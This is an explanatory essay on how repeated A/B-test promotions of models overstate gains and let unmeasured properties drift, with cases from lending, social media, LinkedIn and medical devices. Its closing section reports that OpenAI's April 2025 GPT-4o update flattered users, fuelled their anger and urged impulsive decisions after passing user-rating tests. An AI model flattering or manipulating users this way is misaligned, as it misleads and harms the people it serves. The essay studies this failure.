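A single A/B test gives an unbiased estimate of a challenger's gain, but a company promotes the challengers with high estimates, and lucky ones are over-represented among them. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. If the variance of true gains across challengers equals the variance of the measurement error, the expected true gain is half the measured gain, so a challenger that appears to raise sales by 2% can be expected to raise them by 1%.

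The correction is larger if most challengers are bad. Suppose the average challenger lowers sales by 0.5% and the two variances are still equal. The best guess of a challenger's true effect is then midway between that average and its measured effect. If the measured effect is a gain of 0.4%, the best guess is a loss of 0.05%.

Noise can also lead a company to promote the wrong challenger. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the loss from this mistake, called regret, from the overstatement of the winner's effect. Suppose a company tests ten challengers, and both the true effects and the noise have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The winner's measured gain averages 2.18 points and its true gain averages 1.09. The largest true gain among the ten averages 1.54 points and often belongs to a different challenger, so the company's average regret is 0.45 points.

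Berman and colleagues show by simulation that the right correction depends on what the company wants to know. The uncorrected averages worked best for choosing which version to deploy. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, worked best for estimating the winner's true effect when the versions were similar. When one version was much better than the other, luck rarely decided the winner and no correction was needed. Corrections also make estimates more variable, so a company with a well-tuned champion may be unable to tell whether the winning challenger is worth deploying after correcting the bias.

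The bias adds up when a company totals the gains from a year of launches. Suppose it runs 100 experiments, every challenger truly raises bookings by 0.5%, and each test has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Only measured gains above 0.98% are significant, so about 17 challengers launch. Their true gains total 8.4 points, but their measured gains average 1.25% and total 21 points.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, addressed this problem. Shen also described their work in a blog post about Airbnb, where teams chose experiments with significant successful results to launch. As *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, summarises their study, adding up the effects of only the significant experiments can inflate the total, and Lee and Shen proposed estimators that correct for this. The size of the bias follows from the normal distribution. If a company launches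 every challenger whose measured effect exceeds a threshold c, each experiment it runs adds an expected excess of

expected excess = s × φ((c − true effect) / s)

where s is the standard error and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. In the example, the excess is 0.126 points per experiment, or 12.6 points over all 100, which is the gap between 21 and 8.4. The sum includes experiments that did not lead to a launch, because any of them could have done so with better luck. The company doesn't know the true effects, but it can use the measured ones in their place. In this example, subtracting the resulting estimate would remove about 11.2 of the 12.6 points on average.

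After a reader doubted that Shen's correction was very effective, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommended a multilevel model instead in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*. Such a model uses all the experiments together to estimate how widely true effects vary, then uses that estimate to set how far it pulls each result towards the average. The halving rule above is a simple version of the same idea.

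In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler, at Amazon, considers a company that funds its product groups according to the measured gains from their launches. The winner's curse distorts the allocation because a group that runs many small, noisy tests can claim more growth than one that produces the same true gains with larger tests. Kessler shows that a Bayesian estimate, which combines each result with prior beliefs about how large true effects are, removes the problem if those beliefs are correct. A company that expects true effects to vary more than they do will correct too little.

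*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias would persist even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each had a limited number of users. The bias can also mislead a company that compares launch rules on past experiments to choose one, because a rule that exploits noise will look good on those experiments and do badly on new ones. The paper proposes splitting each experiment's data, applying the launch rule to one part and measuring its results on another.

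### How an unmeasured property drifts

Repeated promotion can also change properties that nobody measures. Suppose a news app promotes challengers by reading time, and each one also changes the share of local news in people's feeds. Express both effects in standard deviations across candidates, with zero as the average for each, and let r be the correlation between them. If the two effects are jointly normal, then

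effect on local news = r × effect on reading time + remainder

The remainder averages zero and is independent of reading time, so choosing a candidate by reading time leaves its average at zero. When the company promotes the best of n candidates, the winner's effect on reading time averages i, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected change in local news is therefore

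expected shift per promotion = r × i

If r is −0.2, differences in reading time explain only 4% of the variance in the effects on local news, and a team could easily overlook so weak a relationship. The effect of twenty promotions is nevertheless large:

| Candidates per round | i | Expected change in the metric | Expected change in the unmeasured property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | +11.3 | −2.3 |
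| 10 | 1.54 | +30.8 | −6.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +50.2 | −10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +64.8 | −13.0 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of one candidate's effect. If candidates typically change the share of local news by half a percentage point and each round has ten candidates, the share is expected to fall by about three points over twenty promotions, or only about 0.15 points per promotion.

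Software agents may let a team test ten times as many candidates, which would increase the drift by much less than ten times. But in every row of the table, the property loses 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation the metric gains. Testing fewer candidates therefore reduces the drift only in proportion to the improvement in the metric that the team gives up.

The first row describes a company that promotes its only candidate regardless of the result, so there is no selection. If the company instead promotes a lone challenger only when it beats the champion, the promoted challengers average 0.80 standard deviations above zero on the metric. Twenty such promotions are expected to shift the property by −3.2, but would take about forty tests.

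If the correlation is zero, r × i is zero however many candidates the company tests, so there is no systematic drift. The property still changes by chance because each promoted model has its own remainder. After twenty promotions, the total change can be in either direction and has a standard deviation of about 4.5. With r = −0.2 and ten candidates per round, the chance variation is almost as large, but the property is expected to fall by 6.2, so it ends below its starting point about 92% of the time. Systematic drift grows in proportion to the number of promotions, while chance variation grows with the square root of that number, so in this example drift becomes the larger of the two after about ten promotions.

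Zero correlation with the metric protects the property only if the relationship between the two is roughly linear. Suppose small changes affect neither reading time nor local news, while large changes cut local news and are equally likely to raise or lower reading time. The correlation is zero, but the company promotes the large changes that raise reading time, and local news declines.

The calculation also assumes that candidates are independent, that the effects of successive promotions add up, and that the company measures the metric without noise. Real candidates often resemble one another. If the effects of any two candidates in a round have a correlation of 0.5, the candidates vary less, and the expected shift after twenty promotions with ten candidates each falls from −6.2 to about −4.4. But similar candidates may also share a bias. If they are all trained on clicks, and national stories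 get more clicks, local news will decline even if the company promotes candidates at random.

The total effect of successive promotions may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. A feed with hardly any local news left can't lose much more, so the drift slows. Eppo, a company that sells experimentation software, notes that metrics such as time spent often plateau. Further gains are then harder to find and may increasingly come from making something else worse. The correlation would then become more negative as the champion improved.

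Measurement noise slows the drift by making selection less accurate. When the noise has the same variance as the true effects, the shift is again about −4.4 instead of −6.2. The true gain in the metric falls by the same proportion, from 30.8 to 21.8 standard deviations, so the company still loses as much local news per unit of real improvement in reading time.

### Small losses that pass a guardrail

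If the news app made local news a guardrail metric, it would block any single challenger that caused a large drop. A guardrail does not limit the total loss from many launches, though. Suppose the non-inferiority margin is 1% and the standard error of each test is 0.25 points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a challenger passes if its measured loss is less than

1 − 1.645 × 0.25 = 0.59%

A challenger with a true loss of 0.3% passes about 88% of the time. Twenty such promotions reduce the metric by about 6%, even though each loss is well below the margin.

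Spotify's launch rule also blocks any challenger that makes a metric significantly worse. At a 5% significance level, this check would reduce the pass rate from 88% to about 67%, but at a 1% level it would block almost nothing that the guardrail let through. The published error rates for Spotify's rule apply to one launch decision at a time, so they don't limit the total loss from a year of launches.

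Small losses accumulate only if the promoted models tend to lower the metric. If challengers were as likely to raise podcast listening as to lower it, most gains and losses would cancel, and the guardrail would raise the total slightly by blocking the largest losses. But at a service that promotes models for increasing music listening, each gain may take a little time away from podcasts. A company that repeatedly replaces its champion with a cheaper model may also lose some quality each time.

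Drug researchers, who also use non-inferiority tests, call the same problem biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior drug can become the standard for the next trial, so that effectiveness declines from one generation to the next. Regulators typically want the margin to preserve at least half of the established drug's effect. If each new drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the third replacement would have an eighth of the original effect.

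*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin does not, on average, protect against this decline. Product teams have the same incentive as the researchers it describes, who may set wide margins to avoid the time and expense of very large trials.

Biocreep is more likely when patients do not stick to their assigned treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of the difference between the treatments. The same thing can happen in an A/B test if people get the champion on one device and the challenger on another.

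Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated biocreep in diagnostic software. They measured the software's sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy people it clears. The simulated regulator automatically approves an update if it is better on either measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. Each proposed update makes one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one gets worse. Each update looks acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points.

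When the regulator compared each proposal only with the model in use, it approved about nine updates over 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from 79% to 72%, and specificity fell by almost as much. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer acting in good faith may propose slightly worse models while trying to make its product simpler or cheaper. They consider the risk of such a decline greater for software than for drugs because software updates are quick and easy to release.

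### Holdouts, old champions and loss budgets

A company can measure the total effect of its launches by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on an older version for a long time. Suppose a shop has 20 million regular visitors, 5% of whom buy something in a given month, and keeps 1 million of them on last year's models. It can then estimate the total effect of the year's launches on the share of visitors who buy to within about 0.9%, which is precise enough to detect a cumulative loss of 6%. The estimate also avoids the winner's curse, because the shop assigns the holdout before it knows which challengers will win.

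Companies that use holdouts often find a smaller total gain than their experiments indicated. Eppo says the winner's curse may be the strongest reason for the gap. Other causes are novelty effects that fade and changes that interfere with each other, such as several additions that clutter the same page.

Holdouts keep improvements from some users. If the year's launches raise sales by 10%, the shop gives up that gain on 5% of its visitors. Its engineers also have to maintain the old version. This is the main drawback according to Split's *Experiment results put together are a lot more than my actual growth*, since outdated code has to stay in place until a six-month test ends.

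The difference between the holdout and other users can also be misleading. If the company stops retraining the old model, its performance will decline as conditions change, making the new launches look better than they are. If the company retrains it on everyone's data, the old model learns from cases that its successors selected. A holdout shows only the combined effect of the launches, so the company needs further tests to find out which one caused a loss. But it preserves a comparison group in which the company can later measure something it had not thought of at the start.

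Another safeguard is to compare every challenger with a fixed older champion as well as with the current one. If the margin is 1%, a challenger will then usually fail the test once a series of small losses adds up to more than 1%. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends setting non-inferiority margins partly from the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug, so that each new drug has to preserve a benefit that those trials established.

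To compare each challenger with a fixed old model, the company has to keep that model running and give it a share of each test's traffic. This may become impossible if the model needs data that the company no longer collects. The comparison also becomes too lenient as the champion improves. If the current champion is 10% better than the fixed model, a challenger can lose almost all of that gain and still pass.

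Feng and colleagues also simulated a scenario in which the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. A regulator that compared them only with the original model approved more than 40 updates and ended with sensitivity and specificity of about 75%. One that compared them with the latest approved model made about three updates and ended at 80%. Comparing with the original model had prevented most of the decline in the earlier simulation, where the models kept getting worse, but it did little to protect improvements made since the original.

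A loss budget limits the total decline directly. A company might allow podcast listening to fall by no more than 1% in a year, however many launches there are. To guarantee this in advance for twenty launches, it could reduce the margin for each from 1% to 0.05%, but each test would then need 400 times as many users.

Keeping a running total of the measured effects of all launches takes far fewer resources. In the example above, where each of the twenty launches has a true loss of 0.3%, the measured losses add up to about 4.8%, with a standard error of about one point. The decline is now obvious, even though it was hard to detect in any single test. The measured total is less than the true 6% because of the winner's curse, since challengers that happened to show larger losses failed the guardrail. Split suggests simulating the total many times by drawing a plausible effect for each launch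 from its confidence interval, and adding the selection effect to make the result more realistic.

When the running total reaches the budget, the company has to reject any challenger that would lower the metric further until another launch restores it. It may then turn down a valuable challenger in November because less valuable ones used up the budget in the spring. The total also excludes effects that appear only after a test ends, so the company still needs an occasional holdout.

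Feng and colleagues also tested a policy that limits mistaken approvals by requiring a new model to pass a comparison with every previously approved model, starting with the oldest. Each comparison uses up some of the permitted risk of error, and the policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any fifteen-round window to at most 0.2. In the simulation where the proposed models kept getting worse, sensitivity fell by about one point, compared with seven points when the regulator checked new models only against the current one.

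The stricter policy was slower to approve good models. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the current model, its average sensitivity over twenty rounds was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% under the simpler rule. When the models' relative performance kept changing, average sensitivity under the error budget was 69%, compared with 71% for a regulator that never approved an update. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such procedures control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues found that, even under stable conditions, automatic approval could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic rule.

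## Properties the test does not measure

A guardrail or a loss budget can protect a property only if the company measures it. An unmeasured property is any effect of a model that is not included in the success metrics or the guardrails. Such a property can drift a little with each promotion, as local news did in the earlier example, or change sharply in a single promotion. Properties go unmeasured for five main reasons.

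Sometimes a test doesn't measure a property because nobody has thought of it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which few people would think to check for. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer in the stored images. There would be no ink in a clinic where the model examines the skin before a doctor does.

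Other properties are hard to quantify. LinkedIn wants its job search to return relevant results, but relevance is a matter of judgement. *SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) describes a fault that raised the share of poor matches among the top ten results by 40% in a week. LinkedIn's closest behavioural measure of relevance, the ratio of jobs that users dismissed to jobs they applied for, hardly changed.

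A new model may also affect people outside the test. If a navigation app tries a model that shortens journeys by sending drivers through a quiet residential street, the test will record the shorter journeys but not the extra traffic for the residents, who are in neither group.

A harm can be too rare for the sample. Suppose a challenger handles n cases without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as

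upper limit = 3/n

A chatbot that gives no dangerous medical advice in 10,000 test conversations could still give it in up to 3 of every 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that is up to 300 a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without dangerous advice, and someone has to be able to recognise such advice if it appears. To detect with the usual 80% power that a challenger has doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a company needs even more, about 2.4 million conversations in each group.

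Finally, an overall average can hide a loss in one category. Before releasing a new search model, LinkedIn found that the model returned 16% fewer good results for company searches. If those searches made up 5% of the total, the overall number of good results would fall by only 0.8%, and a small gain on other searches would offset the drop.

More traffic makes rare harms easier to detect, and separate results for each kind of case show differences that an average can hide, but neither helps with a property that nobody has thought of.

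### Equal scores, different behaviour

A challenger can match the champion on every metric and still behave differently in situations the test did not cover. D'Amour and colleagues traced this problem to underspecification, which occurs when a training process can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

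growth rate = β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10, and it fits β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. Which pair the computer settles on depends on where it starts its search.

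Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so the training data leave far more undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The average fell because pixelated photographs are harder, but the wider spread shows that each copy's accuracy on them depended largely on chance. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

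Models that perform about equally well can also differ in how much they reflect a social stereotype. The researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT that scored how similar two sentences were. All of them did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings. But when the sentences named professions, some versions' scores followed the real proportions of men and women in those jobs much more closely than others, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

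A live test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A trial in hospitals with familiar cameras would not have shown which copy would work after those hospitals bought a new type. A company therefore has to check such properties again after each promotion, even if the challenger is the old model retrained with a new seed.

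Researchers often call the wider phenomenon model multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines it with two conditions. The models must be within a set tolerance of each other on every performance metric, and they must differ by more than a set amount on some other measure, such as their individual predictions, the explanations for those predictions, or their fairness. A challenger that ties with the champion and passes every guardrail meets the first condition, but the launch rule does not test the second.

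*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, across several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patients. A patient's result could therefore depend on which model a hospital happened to choose. Larger models disagreed less because they were more accurate.

Accuracy limits disagreement because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If each is wrong in a share e of cases, they disagree in at most 2e. The ResNet-50 copies were wrong on 24% of the ordinary photographs, so any two could have disagreed on up to 48%. They disagreed on only 16% because they often made the same mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, likewise concludes that multiplicity may be far milder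 than worst-case analysis suggests. How far the models' predictions overlap matters more than how many good models there are. But models that mostly agree under ordinary conditions may disagree more under others. When D'Amour and colleagues showed the same copies everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, disagreement rose to 51%.

### Equal profit, unequal approval rates

In lending, multiplicity means that two models can produce the same profit while approving different people. In the earlier example, two models each approved 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, with 4,500 applicants approved by both. Suppose the 500 people approved only by the champion and the 500 approved only by the challenger repay equally well. Suppose also that 2,000 of the applicants are Black and 8,000 are white, and that both models approve 800 of the Black applicants, only the champion approves another 75, and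 only the challenger approves another 150.

| | Champion | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 875 of 2,000 (43.8%) | 950 of 2,000 (47.5%) |
| White applicants approved | 4,125 of 8,000 (51.6%) | 4,050 of 8,000 (50.6%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.85 | 0.94 |

A test that compares profit would end in a tie, and the lender would keep the champion without learning that the challenger treated the two groups more equally.

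Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. A court asks whether the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that model multiplicity bears directly on the last question, because there will often be many equally accurate ways to choose among applicants, and some will harm a protected group less than others.

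To find such an alternative, a lender trains many versions of its model and compares their accuracy and approval ratios. It can vary both the settings and the type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that a random forest and a linear model may be equally accurate even though they predict in fundamentally different ways.

Upstart's lending model uses information about applicants' education alongside the usual credit data. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could disadvantage communities of color. They and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) explains that the monitor searched for an alternative model if a group's approval rate was less than 0.90 of the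 comparison group's and the difference was statistically significant. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Women also had lower approval rates, but their ratio did not fall below the threshold.

The monitor found a model that would probably have been workable and had smaller disparities for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to the new model and to later updates. Any audit that takes longer than the interval between promotions will finish after the model it examined has been replaced.

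Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations of its fair lending monitor, Relman Colfax, but the two could not agree on how well an alternative model has to perform. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) argues that nobody knows a model's future performance exactly, so an alternative should count as comparable if it is likely to perform within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart replied that this would reduce accuracy too much. It said in a statement that it had offered its own alternative, which could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might require an alternative to match the current model's measured performance, but warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt one.

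The dispute resembles one over how large a non-inferiority margin should be. Requiring an equal score favours the current model, because the winner's curse has probably inflated its score. But Upstart had some reason to worry about accuracy, since small losses accepted at every update can add up, as in biocreep.

### US disparate-impact rules in 2026

In 2024 several federal and state regulators were telling firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives when developing algorithms. Federal policy has since reversed. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the CFPB now reads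 the Act as banning discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and does not read that phrase as covering effects.

Lenders are still prohibited from deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic, whether to advantage or disadvantage people. Some lenders may therefore now hesitate to choose one model over another for approving more Black applicants.

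The CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission announced on 7 August it would bring no more disparate-impact claims, and that 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to disparate-impact protections.

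The doctrine also continues to apply to mortgages. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act covers loans secured on homes, and that the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, where champion-challenger tests are also common.

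The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the rule, so it may not last. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that consumer advocates are also challenging the rule in Washington, where the CFPB has asked a federal judge to uphold it. The rule was still in force on 8 November, when Legal 500 published *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

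According to National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, the Act protects anyone who followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid. Lenders may therefore face little liability for what they did while the rule applied. A car lender could stop calculating approval ratios with less legal risk than before, though state law might still apply. The lender's profit and test results would look the same, and the ratio could fall over many promotions without anyone noticing.

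### What Twitter's engagement ranking selected

Social media companies face the same problem with the content they promote. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ordered people's timelines by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it. Its randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first, so a test that used time spent as its criterion would have chosen engagement ranking.

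Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked at what else Twitter's ranking changed. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet from both sets, in random order. The study compared each person's two timelines rather than assigning people to groups. The researchers registered their hypotheses and outcomes in advance.

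| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

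On average, people liked the engagement timeline slightly better, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the newest-first timeline. A single satisfaction score would not have shown this difference. The engagement timeline also left readers happier, but angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings to keep people coming back.

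The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person valued most, out of the roughly twenty in the study. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that adopted stated preference as its success metric might therefore reduce anger but also reduce people's exposure to opposing views, which the metric would not measure. Ratings can also mislead if people give high marks to a chatbot that flatters them.

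The audit measured immediate reactions, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues note that a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, which lasted up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation. But an experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't show how a ranking affects what everyone posts.

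### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's experience suggests how large that effect on posting could be. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company was trying to correct an important omission in its time-spent metric, which treated passive video watching as a success.

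In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal described internal Facebook documents about the new criterion. A like earned a post one point, while a substantial comment earned 30. Angry arguments produce many comments, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

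An A/B test would have had difficulty detecting that parties changed the tone of their posts in response to Facebook's new ranking, just as it misses advertisers' reactions. A party writes the same posts for both test groups and has little reason to change them while a new ranking reaches only a few people. After a full launch, a change in tone can affect everyone who follows politics, including people who don't use Facebook.

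The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Zuckerberg added in October 2021 that Facebook had made the change knowing people would spend less time on the site, because research suggested it would be better for their well-being. This answers the charge that the company chose the metric to make people angry, but not the parties' claim that they had changed what they posted. That claim rests on the parties' own estimates, which can't show how much the ranking affected voters.

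### Adding a measure of relevance at LinkedIn

The obvious remedy is to measure more properties. LinkedIn's SAGE system adds a direct measure of relevance to its tests by using language models to grade search results. Product experts write a policy that defines a good match and grade a few hundred examples from 0 to 4. A large language model then grades the same examples, and people investigate where the grades differ. They may correct the policy, the model's instructions or the experts' grades.

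Le and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In searches for people, agreement between the model and the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.77 over four rounds of revision, compared with 0.83 between experts. LinkedIn then trained a much smaller model to imitate the large one. The smaller model's agreement with the experts is 0.73 for people and 0.72 for jobs. It costs about 1/92 as much to run, so LinkedIn can grade tens of millions of results a day.

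The early gain in agreement partly reflects changes to the human grades. In the first round, which raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.71, LinkedIn corrected errors in human grades that differed from the model's. Experts checked the corrections, and the model had often found evidence in a long job advert or profile that a person had missed. But a review of disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the experts and the model share.

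The new measure detected the 40% rise in poor matches that LinkedIn's behavioural measure missed, and it revealed the loss on company searches before any user saw the results. It also cut the time needed to choose candidates for live testing from two weeks to three days, because LinkedIn no longer had to wait for people to click.

LinkedIn used the grades in two A/B tests of its job alerts as well:

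| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor matches in the top ten | −28.9% | −50.9% |
| Good matches found in the top ten | +10.1% | +16.5% |
| Daily users of LinkedIn | +0.12% | +0.13% |

The grades were not fully independent, because LinkedIn trained the ranking model in these tests to imitate the small grading model that also scored the results. The challenger therefore learned the grader's mistakes as well as its sound judgements, and repeating those mistakes could not lower its grades.

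Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are poor, and the grader recognises 80 of them. A ranking model that has learned to match the grader's judgements replaces those 80 with results the grader accepts. If half the available replacements are poor, and the grader again misses one poor result in five, about 13 of the 80 new results will be poor. The grader's count of poor results falls from 80 to zero, while the true number falls from 100 to about 33. Users are much better off, but the metric overstates the improvement, and the team has no reason to look for the remaining 33.

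The rise in daily users is better evidence of a real benefit because the grader is not used to measure it. But it does not measure relevance alone. Le and colleagues attribute some of the rise to job alerts, which bring people back to the site. LinkedIn could send more of them because it found more good jobs.

To check the grader, LinkedIn could ask experts to grade a random sample of live results without seeing the grader's scores, and keep the experts' grades out of the training data. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about 16 poor matches, enough to show that the reported zero was wrong. The company would need new samples as the ranking model changed, since each promotion favours results that the current grader scores highly.

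Each added guardrail also requires larger tests, and each added success metric comes under the same selection pressure as the others. A company can avoid some of that pressure by tracking a property without using it to choose models, and intervening only when it falls a long way. A news app might check the share of local news once a year and correct the feed if the share has dropped. Teams then have less opportunity to learn what raises the share, but a decline can go uncorrected for up to a year.

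## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and tests of chatbots on their users

Chatbot companies also test new models on live users, and users' ratings of the answers are among the main metrics. In April 2025 OpenAI ran such a test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in the test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it to everyone. The company began to withdraw it four days after the release started. The new model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

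### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the company made the decision. The company's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the resulting model as a whole. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They affected the model's use of feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data.

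OpenAI evaluated the combined model offline on skills such as maths and coding, and ran safety evaluations that focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product.

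The offline and A/B results were generally good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions justified holding back a model with good scores, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

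Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously, for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article in The New York Times. The details that follow rest on those interviews. OpenAI built many versions of the update and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team.

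The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three of the employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The employees were interviewed months later and may remember their doubts as sharper than they were, but OpenAI was explaining a bad launch and also had a reason to describe the warning as vague.

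### Approval in training and at launch

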